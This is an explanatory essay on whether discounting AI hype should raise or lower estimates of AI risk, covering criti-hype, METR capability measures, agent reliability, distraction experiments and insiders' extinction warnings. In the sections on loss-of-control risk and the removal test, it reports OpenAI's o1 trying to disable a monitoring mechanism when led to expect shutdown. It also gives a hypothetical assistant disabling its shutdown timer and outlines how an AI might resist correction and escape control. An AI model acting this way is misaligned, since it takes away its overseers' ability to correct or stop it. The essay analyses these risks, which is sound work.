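# Whether discounting AI hype should lower or raise estimates of AI risk

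## The question and the terms it depends on

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make large claims about what their systems can do now and will soon be able to do. Many people think these claims go well beyond the evidence, but they disagree about what that implies for the dangers of AI. The disagreement became a public quarrel in December 2024, after Platformer published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, an essay in which the technology journalist Casey Newton sorted AI's critics into two camps.

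The first camp, in Newton's account, consists mostly of outsiders and holds that AI "is fake and sucks". They think that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have permanent limits, that making them bigger improves them less and less, and that the industry will never earn back its investment. The second camp, which Newton joined, holds that AI "is real and dangerous", and he associated it with people who build or study the systems. He cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the next year as evidence that AI was real. As evidence of the danger, he cited Amazon's chief security officer, who had seen attempted attacks on the company rise from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months. Newton argued that critics who dwell on chatbots' blunders take phony comfort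 in thinking the industry will soon collapse.

Newton's main example of the first camp was the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called the choice a false dichotomy. He considered language models both "wildly overrated" and "already dangerous", because a model that is unreliable on facts can still produce propaganda, and an army could choose targets with a model that makes things up. He also wanted governments to start preparing for far stronger AI, because he thought even a 5% chance that he was wrong about diminishing returns justified it.

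David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, went further in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, arguing that generative AI is dangerous specifically because it does not work as advertised. His example was ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that cities bought to locate gunfire. Early on, journalists assumed that the product worked and worried about surveillance. Karpf argued that the more immediate problem was an error rate that never became low enough to rely on, so that police forces wasted money, failed to solve crimes and harassed innocent people. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, the educator Benjamin Riley (2024) described eight groups of sceptics, plus Marcus as a case of his own, and asked whether each group thought AI was fake or that it sucked. His answer was no for seven groups and "kind of" for the eighth, a "neo-Luddite wing"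 of journalists hostile to Silicon Valley.

These replies show that Newton's division misdescribes who believes what. He half conceded this in his essay, granting that Marcus never quite says AI is fake and remarking at the end that both camps think AI could go very badly. But he was also complaining about the effect on readers, who may hear that AI is overrated and conclude that there is little to fear. Marcus doubted that sceptics comfort anybody. Neither man offered evidence on how many people draw that conclusion, and whether it is sound is a separate question.

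Marcus and Yann LeCun, who both appear in the replies, agree about the hype but disagree about the danger. LeCun, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of modern AI, has said that language models "suck", which is harsher than anything Marcus could recall saying about them. Yet Marcus criticises LeCun for playing down the risks. Members of what Riley calls the "Princeton school", named after the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, doubt that AI will kill everyone but also document the damage that oversold prediction software does in health care and policing.

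Should learning that AI is overhyped make people less worried about its risks, or more? Suppose a hospital buys a program to summarise patients' records. The vendor says it misses one drug allergy in a thousand, but an independent test finds that it misses one in a hundred. One reader of the test thinks an industry that falls so far short of its claims is a long way from building machines that could escape human control, and lowers their estimate of AI risk. Another accepts the same finding but thinks about the patients who could be harmed, and raises theirs.

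### Hype, capability, reliability and deployment

Hype is a claim about a technology that goes beyond what the evidence supports when the claim is made. Karpf recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of the field, insisted in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. That counts as hype even if Hinton believed it. A claim that went beyond the evidence was still hype if it later comes true.

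Capability is what a system can do at its best on a given kind of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the capabilities of current AI as "jagged", meaning that the same system can excel on a hard test and fail at something basic. For example, the evaluation organisation METR recently found that models were improving fast on programming tasks that a computer can check, but when it had them design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A claim about "what AI can do" is therefore hard to adjust up or down if it doesn't name a kind of task.

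Reliability is how consistently a system does a task correctly in ordinary use. It can differ from capability, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) worked out how to measure the difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested agents, meaning AI systems that take actions such as browsing the web or issuing refunds, and ran every task five times. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because a user knows what to expect of it. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04.

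Two agents can each succeed in half of all their runs and still differ in consistency. If the first always completes the same half of the tasks and never completes the rest, its consistency is 1. If the second has an even chance on every task, its consistency falls to 0 over many runs. Both would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark, which reports the average success rate. Besides consistency, Rabanser and colleagues measured whether agents coped with rephrased instructions and technical faults, and whether their stated confidence matched their results. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. They used only two sets of tasks. Reliability improved moderately on the set of 26 and hardly at all on the set of 165, so the size of the gap probably depends a good deal on the kind of task.

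Deployment means putting a system to real use. It includes the system's access to people, data and other software, and how much humans check its work. Karpf observes that if ShotSpotter had failed only in a laboratory, the loss would have fallen on the company and its investors. It became a public problem when police departments installed it. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest. Such an agent may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but an unacceptable replacement for that person.

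### Three kinds of risk

Failure risk is the risk of harm from a system that does its job badly. For instance, New York City launched a chatbot to answer questions from businesses, and it gave them advice that was illegal to follow. Nobody intended this, and the system didn't need to be very capable to do it.

Misuse risk is the risk that people will use a system to do harm. Karpf's 2023 essay *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies* gives an example from outside AI. Apple's AirTag, a small tracker for finding lost keys, also lets a stalker follow a woman by dropping one into her bag. The harm depends on the tracker working as intended. A swindler who has a chatbot write convincing fake bank emails exploits AI in the same way. Karpf adds that people who imagine such harms can slip into what the historian Lee Vinsel named criti-hype, which is criticism that accepts inflated claims about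 a product and turns them into warnings.

Loss-of-control risk is the risk that capable AI systems will pursue aims their makers did not intend and that nobody will be able to stop them. A small example would be an AI office assistant that is told to finish a job overnight and switches off the timer its owner set to shut it down. Developers have provoked similar behaviour in tests. Newton quotes OpenAI's report that its model o1 tried to disable a monitoring mechanism in 5% of trials in which testers led it to believe that it would be shut down while acting on its goal. Newton thought this was probably no reason to panic, since OpenAI had left the model free to misbehave. The larger danger people have in mind is that such an attempt succeeds and cannot be undone.

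Bengio and colleagues instead group unreliable systems and loss of control together as "malfunctions", because in both cases the system departs from what its makers or users intended. For the question of hype, it is better to separate the two, because a city chatbot can mislead a shopkeeper by being bad at its job, while a system must be very capable in some respect to evade every attempt to stop it. Bengio and colleagues also list "systemic" risks, such as upheaval in the labour market, which may arise even when systems work properly and nobody abuses them.

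### What a risk estimate has to specify

Bengio and colleagues define risk in their glossary as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Engineers often multiply the two, and Rabanser and colleagues do so when they score how safely an agent behaves. They give a low-severity breach of the rules a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity breach a weight of 1. An agent that commits a low-severity breach in 4% of its tasks then has a risk of 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, and an agent that commits a high-severity breach in 1% of its tasks has a risk of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The two risks are equal, though few hospitals would find the two agents equally acceptable. Partly for this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, where good average behaviour could hide a rare disaster.

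An estimate that others can check therefore has to name the harm, the people it would fall on, a date and a probability. "AI is a serious risk" has none of these, and "a 10% chance of catastrophe" has only a probability. For example, a person might give a 30% chance that within a year some shopkeeper in New York pays a fine for following the city chatbot's advice, and a 2% chance that by 2040 AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and most people have died as a result (these figures are invented). On learning that AI is overhyped, this person could raise the first figure to 40% and lower the second to 1% without contradiction, but would have no clear answer if asked only whether "AI risk" had gone up or down.

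### Three things a capability discount can mean

The term "overhyped" is just as vague. A capability discount is the amount by which someone scales back claims about AI, and those claims can be about what systems can do today, how reliably they do it, or how fast they will improve.

METR's best-known measure shows how the three can differ. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff collect over a hundred software tasks, time skilled people on most of them, and fit a curve that gives a model's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts success 80% of the time.

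Suppose a company announces a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, and says both figures double every four months. Three colleagues each reject one part of the announcement. Ana thinks the test tasks were too easy, so she halves both horizons. Ben accepts the 16-hour figure but thinks the model is so erratic that its 80% horizon is only 1 hour. Chloe accepts both horizons but expects them to double only once a year.

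| | 50% horizon today | 80% horizon today | 50% horizon in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 16 hours | 4 hours | 1,024 hours |
| Ana (lower ability) | 8 hours | 2 hours | 512 hours |
| Ben (lower reliability) | 16 hours | 1 hour | 1,024 hours |
| Chloe (slower progress) | 16 hours | 4 hours | 64 hours |

All three would say that the company exaggerates. Ana's doubt amounts to a four-month delay, the time one doubling takes. Chloe agrees with the company about the present, but their estimates for two years from now differ by a factor of 16. Ben's doubt matters most to someone deciding whether to give the model a four-hour job today.

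The 80% horizon is only a rough stand-in for reliability in the strict sense. METR found that, on tasks of about an hour and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Success half the time therefore depended partly on the task and partly on chance, and only repeated runs of the same task can separate the two.

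Real disputes are similar. According to Newsroom America, METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reported that abilities were still rising fast and were becoming harder to measure. Nine days later, in a reanalysis on LessWrong titled *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how far METR's results depend on its estimates of how long people need for each task. A systematic error in those estimates could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Dividing every published horizon by 2.3 would therefore barely change the pace, and at four months per doubling it would set the trend back by a little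 under five months.

Marcus's main doubt was about pace. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, a second reply to Newton, he wrote that few sceptics deny that models improved rapidly between 2020 and 2022, and that the question is whether they will keep improving at the same rate. Bengio and colleagues also leave that question open, writing that progress could plateau, slow, continue steadily or accelerate sharply by 2030.

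A forecaster can also know the present level well and misjudge the speed. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, knew that the best model measured so far had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and gave 24 hours as a middle guess for the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Despite that uncertainty, Cotra already judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

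## What criti-hype means and what it does not

The word "criti-hype", which Karpf used, comes from a 2021 essay in which Lee Vinsel defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes the essay at length. Vinsel had noticed that promoters of AI, self-driving cars or genetic engineering predict enormous changes to society and dwell on the benefits. He thought many critics merely "invert boosters' messages", accepting that the changes will be enormous but describing them as disasters.

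Meta, for example, gains if investors believe its advertising is uncannily good at making people buy things, a claim that the writer Cory Doctorow mocks as a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Meta controls its users' minds has accepted the sales pitch. If the advertising works only a little better than other advertising, the warning is wrong for the same reason as the pitch, and an investor who reads the warning may think more highly of the product.

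A warning is criti-hype only if it depends on a claim about a technology's power that goes beyond the evidence. The critic's motives don't matter. Vinsel's targets included university researchers who won grants to study the ethics of one "emerging technology" after another, and their work would count as criti-hype whether or not they believed the predictions they started from.

The word "criti-hype" covers more than predictions of catastrophe. UMBAU's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* notes that Vinsel's own example of an academic who engaged in criti-hype was Shoshana Zuboff, who writes about corporate surveillance. In *Start Where the Pain Is*, published by the American education policy centre NEPC, the education researcher Neil Selwyn admits how easy it is in his own field to attack emotion-detecting AI and brain-wave headbands without checking whether schools use them, and hardly any do.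 If Karpf's account is right, the journalists who worried that ShotSpotter's microphones would work too well made a similar mistake.

### Wishful worries, and the "if" that becomes a "then"

In 2019 the historian David Brock had described a related habit, which he called "wishful worries". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who apply the phrase to scenarios of human extinction through AI, quote his definition of these worries as "problems that it would be nice to have", as opposed to the suffering people already face. For example, one text on nanotechnology discussed the claim that it would let people live longer, healthier lives, then raised the question of how many more people the Earth could sustain. Only a society that had made great progress against disease would have to worry about that. Human extinction is not a nice problem to have, so the phrase fits AI catastrophe only loosely, though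 a developer might enjoy the implied compliment that its products could become powerful enough to end the world.

The crowded Earth example comes from *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007), a critique of what Nordmann, a philosopher, called speculative ethics. He noticed that such arguments open with a possibility ("if people come to live much longer") and continue with a problem that demands attention now ("we must decide how many the Earth can hold"). By the second half of the sentence, the speaker treats the possibility as settled. In his most extreme case, if doctors could ever stop people ageing, it would be reasonable to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann objected to a shortened version, in which anyone who doubts that the research will succeed is already complicit in murder.

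Extrapolation can have the same effect. Nordmann quotes draft minutes from a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute four years later. According to the draft, they might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if they kept improving at a similar rate. Nordmann doubted that there was any such trend, since spelling by concentrating differs from communicating a thought.

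Fourteen years before Vinsel's essay, Nordmann also argued that opponents could strengthen the promoters' story, because even people who reject an imagined future with moral outrage lend it credibility. He considered ethical concern a scarce resource, and thought that devoting it to incredible futures left less for technologies already changing people's lives.

He did not object to every warning about the future. He criticized people who engage in speculative ethics for skipping a step that was taken with global warming. In that case, the public and politicians convinced themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, before they looked for ways to slow it.

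Deciding which futures deserve the complaint is harder. One of Nordmann's examples was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that anyone who pictures the world of 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could turn out false. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is not a reason to take it seriously. That is fair as a point of logic, but Bostrom's caution has held up better than Nordmann's disbelief now that AI systems complete software jobs that take skilled people many hours.

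They also disagreed about the burden of proof. Nordmann wanted evidence from the person who raises the alarm. Price (2024), also a philosopher, argued in *Big bang, low bar* that the burden shifts as the possible harm grows, because wrongly dismissing a disaster does far more harm than wrongly preparing for one. Price's example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggested commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might threaten everyone.

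An obvious objection is that people could then forbid almost anything by describing a terrible enough outcome, however unlikely. Price accepted this in general but thought it didn't apply to AI, because people's estimates of the probability of disaster are far from tiny. His argument therefore relies on estimates that someone who distrusts AI hype may reject. But they would have to discount those estimates almost entirely for his argument to fail, since cutting a 10% chance of catastrophe to 1% still leaves a figure 100,000 times as high as Price's 1 in 10 million.

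Nordmann's position also has a practical problem, because people who wait until a technology exists to discuss its dangers may be too late to influence its development. Armin Grunwald, who took part in the same debate over nanotechnology, proposed a compromise in which speculation about future technologies is acceptable if the speculator makes clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. Under this rule, someone could describe an AI takeover as long as readers could tell which steps evidence supports and which are guesses.

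### Four other charges

People who use the word criti-hype often mix it with other accusations: that companies spread frightening predictions as marketing or to get the regulation they want, that the public is in a moral panic, or that talk of future disaster distracts from present harm. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which introduces Vinsel and his essay, shifts to the marketing accusation within a few lines, remarking that "that's what people tell you when they're selling something". These accusations are separate from criti-hype, since any of them could be true of a warning that rests on excellent evidence, and a warning that is pure criti-hype could fit none of them.

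The marketing charge is about intentions. To support it, a critic would need internal messages, testimony from former employees, or a pattern that is hard to explain otherwise, such as executives who predict catastrophe in interviews and laugh about it in private. Public material is easier to get. In *Ask Me Anything*, for example, Bareis (2026) used company websites, blog posts and interviews by prominent technology figures, and *New York Times* articles to reconstruct how ChatGPT became so hyped. These sources can show who made a claim and how it spread, but they are weaker evidence of intentions, because a sincere executive and a cynical one may give the same interview.

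The charge about regulation has two versions, which predict different things. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote, in a passage Price quotes, that the idea of all-powerful AI "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The more familiar version is that large companies welcome strict rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them. A critic has to choose one version, then compare what the companies asked for with what legislators passed and check who paid for it. Executives' signatures on warnings are not enough evidence, especially since many academics with no company to protect signed the same warnings.

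A moral panic is a wave of public alarm out of proportion to the harm. Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Mind of the Censor and the Eye of the Beholder* describes how the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham stirred up a national panic over comic books. Comic-book publishers were not boasting that their products could reshape children's characters, so Wertham was not turning a promoter's claim into a warning, and his campaign was not criti-hype. To identify a panic, researchers would compare how alarmed people are with the harm done. For human extinction, they can measure the alarm, but there can be no record of past harm to compare it with, so the dispute is again about how probable extinction is.

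### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction charge is that hearing about extinction causes people to give less attention or money to problems such as biased software, misinformation and lost jobs. Vinsel made a similar complaint in 2024. By Selwyn's account, he urged researchers to begin with people's actual suffering and only then ask what part technology plays in it. But his complaint was about how researchers choose their topics, and a topic can be a poor choice even if nobody has exaggerated anything.

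In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Across the three studies, participants rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

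The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the February study, the belief that AI could cause these harms rose by 0.18 points. In May, as the distraction charge predicts, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses, this result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the larger June study found no such drop.

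The June participants also considered existential risks clearly less likely than immediate ones, which is hard to reconcile with a public panic about extinction, at least in mid-2024.

These experiments are good evidence about how a handful of headlines affects individual opinions. They are less informative about distraction as critics usually mean it, which includes how institutions divide limited resources. A participant can rate both kinds of danger highly, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were people, likewise describes the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

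In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the distraction argument from articles and interviews in which critics had made it. In their version, the first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't yet exist. The second premise is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues considered whether each effect was happening, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

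They found little support. The success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the growth in generative AI investment, which had risen nearly eightfold since 2022 to $25.2 billion, and investment can also pay for work on current problems. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played dangers down. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, Google's chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

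Swoboda and colleagues accepted that there may be some trade-offs. Removing biased and abusive material from training data, for example, might be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but do nothing to keep a more advanced system under control. They concluded that the distraction claim was largely unsupported. That seems right, but their evidence is a small set of examples from 2024 and earlier, and one member of the team works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They also put much of the burden of proof on the critics, and a lack of proof that warnings distract does not rule out the possibility. A better study would follow similar funders or regulators for several years to test whether those that took up extinction risk cut their work on present harms more than the others did.

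### The removal test

To help judge whether a particular warning is criti-hype, one can list what it assumes the technology can do, remove the assumption that sceptics dispute, and check whether the harm still follows from the rest. Each warning has to be tested separately because, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, different routes to an AI catastrophe assume different capabilities.

One warning about AI is that a superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, will escape human control and destroy humanity. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual reasoning. It is hard to specify exactly what people want from an AI system. Almost any goal gives the system a reason to keep itself running and acquire resources, so it may resist correction. If it can also improve itself until it far surpasses its makers, they will probably be unable to stop it. Without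 the claim that AI will become this capable, the conclusion no longer follows. A smaller risk remains, because goals are still hard to specify. A weaker system may still resist being switched off, as OpenAI's o1 did in a few of its tests, but people could probably stop it.

The result changes if the sceptic disputes only the speed of progress. If someone rejects "within five years" but accepts that superintelligence will come eventually, the whole warning still applies, with a later date.

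A warning can fail the test and still be true. An accurate warning about an asteroid would also fail if one crossed out the asteroid. The test identifies the claim that needs checking, and the warning can be criti-hype only if that claim goes beyond the evidence. The claim's origin also matters. In 1965, decades before companies sold chatbots, the statistician I. J. Good described machines that improve themselves beyond human intelligence. Someone who relies on Good's argument may be wrong, but is not simply reversing the message of a company's press release.

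An alarming warning about AI fraud might assume that an AI system can choose the victims, win their trust over several weeks and move the money without human help. Without that assumption, a chatbot can still write fluent, polite emails in the name of a bank, which hardly anyone disputes. Being able to write in an afternoon what used to take a week helps a swindler even if the chatbot can do nothing else. The warning that swindlers will use AI to defraud people therefore still holds, though the likely damage is smaller.

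Other warnings about misuse vary in how much they assume AI can do. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who took an AI system built to design medicines and had it generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, which required no general intelligence. The warning that a chatbot could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon assumes far more capability, and it is much weaker if sceptics are right that chatbots cannot reliably give such help.

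Some objections to AI make no claim about what it can do, so discounting hype does not affect them. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* argues that talk of hype mixes up technical questions with social, political and economic ones. An illustrator who objects that a company trained its software on her drawings without permission has the same complaint however well the software works.

In the medical case, by contrast, discounting the hype makes the warning stronger, provided that the hospital uses the program in the same way. The vendor says its record-summarising program misses one drug allergy in a thousand, while the independent tester puts the figure at one in a hundred. If the program summarises the records of 20,000 patients with drug allergies in a year (an invented number), replacing the vendor's figure with the tester's raises the estimate of missed allergies from 20 to 200.

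That proviso matters because the managers' belief in the vendor's claim may be why the hospital bought the program and told doctors they could stop reading the full records. The claim is false, and the warning does not depend on it. The test removes the claim from the argument but leaves the managers' belief in place. If the managers learned the true error rate too, they might have a nurse check every summary or cancel the contract, and fewer patients would be harmed.

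## The argument that catastrophe warnings belong with the hype

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent about three years at AI companies, mostly at OpenAI, and he accused both firms of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), replied that Coxon was right. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

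Neither man was saying anything new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same, and Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. But Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people therefore took Hubinger's reply for a blunder or deliberate fear marketing.

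The suspicion dates back to at least 2023. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who argued that year that OpenAI had no reason to worry about scaring off customers when it was selling "fearsome power".

### The argument in four steps

Critics who connect the warnings with hype seldom spell out their whole argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Warnings of catastrophe assume that AI is extremely capable or soon will be.
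2. The claims that AI is so capable come from AI companies, or make money for them.
3. Such claims are unreliable.
4. Without them, the warnings have little support.

People should therefore lower their estimate of the risk.

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the writer Richard Seymour called the warnings "criti-hype". He argued that insiders who describe their product as deadly are also claiming that their work matters more than anything else and deserves enormous investment. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), the podcaster Paris Marx added that stories about escaping AI agents win press coverage and impress investors. Marx considered the industry a poor guide to where its technology is heading, and thought that the companies' effect on the environment was the greater threat.

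In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a Scientific American essay first published in 2023, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna called many of the AI industry's research papers "junk science" that outsiders cannot reproduce. They complained that people who warn of doom then cite this work. One of their examples of junk science was OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data. Nobody outside the company could test this, because OpenAI would not describe the data.

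*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), an academic version of the argument, argues that a financial bubble had inflated the case for extinction risk, that nobody had observed any of the developments that case requires, and that people should therefore become more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near future.

Two other critics make narrower arguments. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), the communication professor Michael Serazio thinks the warnings work as advertising, whether or not anybody intends them to, because an AI powerful enough to end civilisation sounds capable of routine tasks like answering emails. But he also writes that the risks can be real, and a reader could accept everything he says about advertising without changing their estimate of risk. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues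 that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and says explicitly that he objects to the framing and not to the probabilities.

### Does a catastrophe need very capable AI?

It does for loss of control, and Hubinger's estimate seems to be mainly about this danger, since he immediately went on to discuss the problem of aligning a superintelligence.

Accidents and misuse can require much less capability. A government that wrongly believed a mediocre program was fit to control its nuclear missiles could cause a catastrophe by handing over that control.

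So the argument starts from a premise that is true of the best-known warnings but not of all of them.

### Who gains from the warnings

The second step contains two claims with different consequences. We have reason to check a statement when the person making it profits from it, but we may not when only someone else does. A company that sells smoke alarms benefits when the fire service publishes figures on deaths in house fires, but people don't trust the figures less because of it.

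AI companies can profit from talk of their products' power. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) says that Anthropic filed confidentially for its share sale in June 2026 and that OpenAI was preparing one, reportedly aiming at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) blamed a decade of catastrophe warnings for making the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He wrote that venture capitalists put in billions more whenever people cry that AI will kill everyone.

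The evidence for that last causal claim is thin. As Swoboda and colleagues argued, the success of ChatGPT explains the growth in investment more simply.

If warning people about extinction were good for business, we would also expect more of the industry to do it. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". In 2018, Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses the whole subject as unfalsifiable speculation, and *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his reasoning in premises. All three also had money in AI. A critic could reply that Meta and Amazon already had other large businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic depended on persuading investors that something enormous was coming. That is plausible, but it limits the charge to a few companies and leaves the denials as open to suspicion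 as the warnings.

The 2023 congressional testimony of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been interpreted in opposite ways. Bender and Hanna cite his remark that the technology could go "quite wrong" as an allusion to extinction. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says he played the danger down. In 2015 Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The supplement notes that the concerns he listed for Congress included privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity, but not this threat.

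Other evidence suggests that companies sometimes prefer silence. Swoboda and colleagues recount that in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. If the complaint was accurate, OpenAI was suppressing some of the warnings it supposedly wanted to spread.

Regulation is a more complicated case. Fear of catastrophe can support licences, thresholds based on computing power and expensive compliance procedures. Hall et al. (2026) note in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that these may favour established companies, depending on how governments design them. But Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's bill SB 1047, which would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable. The governor vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI also lobbied to weaken parts of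 the European Union's AI law while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. This casts doubt on his commitment to regulation, but it is also odd behaviour for a company that hoped strict rules would shut out its competitors. The warnings can also lead to proposals that no AI company would want, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence.

The worry is older than the companies. Good's argument dates from 1965, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Soares say they told Altman and Musk beforehand that founding OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger, and that they advised Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, against making AI models ever larger. Seymour himself notes that fear of AI was part of the justification for creating OpenAI, and to that extent the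 companies grew out of the warnings.

Many people who share the worry have no financial stake in AI companies. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said in 2023 that she put the chance of AI killing everyone at perhaps 15%, and called herself an optimist. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10%, close to Hubinger's figure.

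People who own no shares in an AI company can still have a financial interest in warning of catastrophe. Marcus guesses that the people he calls Doomers have received close to a billion dollars in funding, and Grba (2025) notes in *Insidious Imaginaries* that money from the technology sector helped the academic study of existential risk to grow. A researcher at a charity set up to prevent AI catastrophe would lose their job if everyone stopped believing in the danger. Hinton's and Khan's views are harder to explain this way.

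Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI and might profit from his own warning if talk of doom raises the value of AI companies, although he also accused OpenAI of behaving irresponsibly, which seems unlikely to promote its shares. The theory that fear attracts investors is disputed, whereas he definitely gave up equity by leaving Anthropic.

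### If the insiders mean what they say

Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Marcus also sees good reason to accept that at least some companies are sincere. Critics who grant this can no longer dismiss the warnings as lies, so they need some other reason to think that insiders are wrong.

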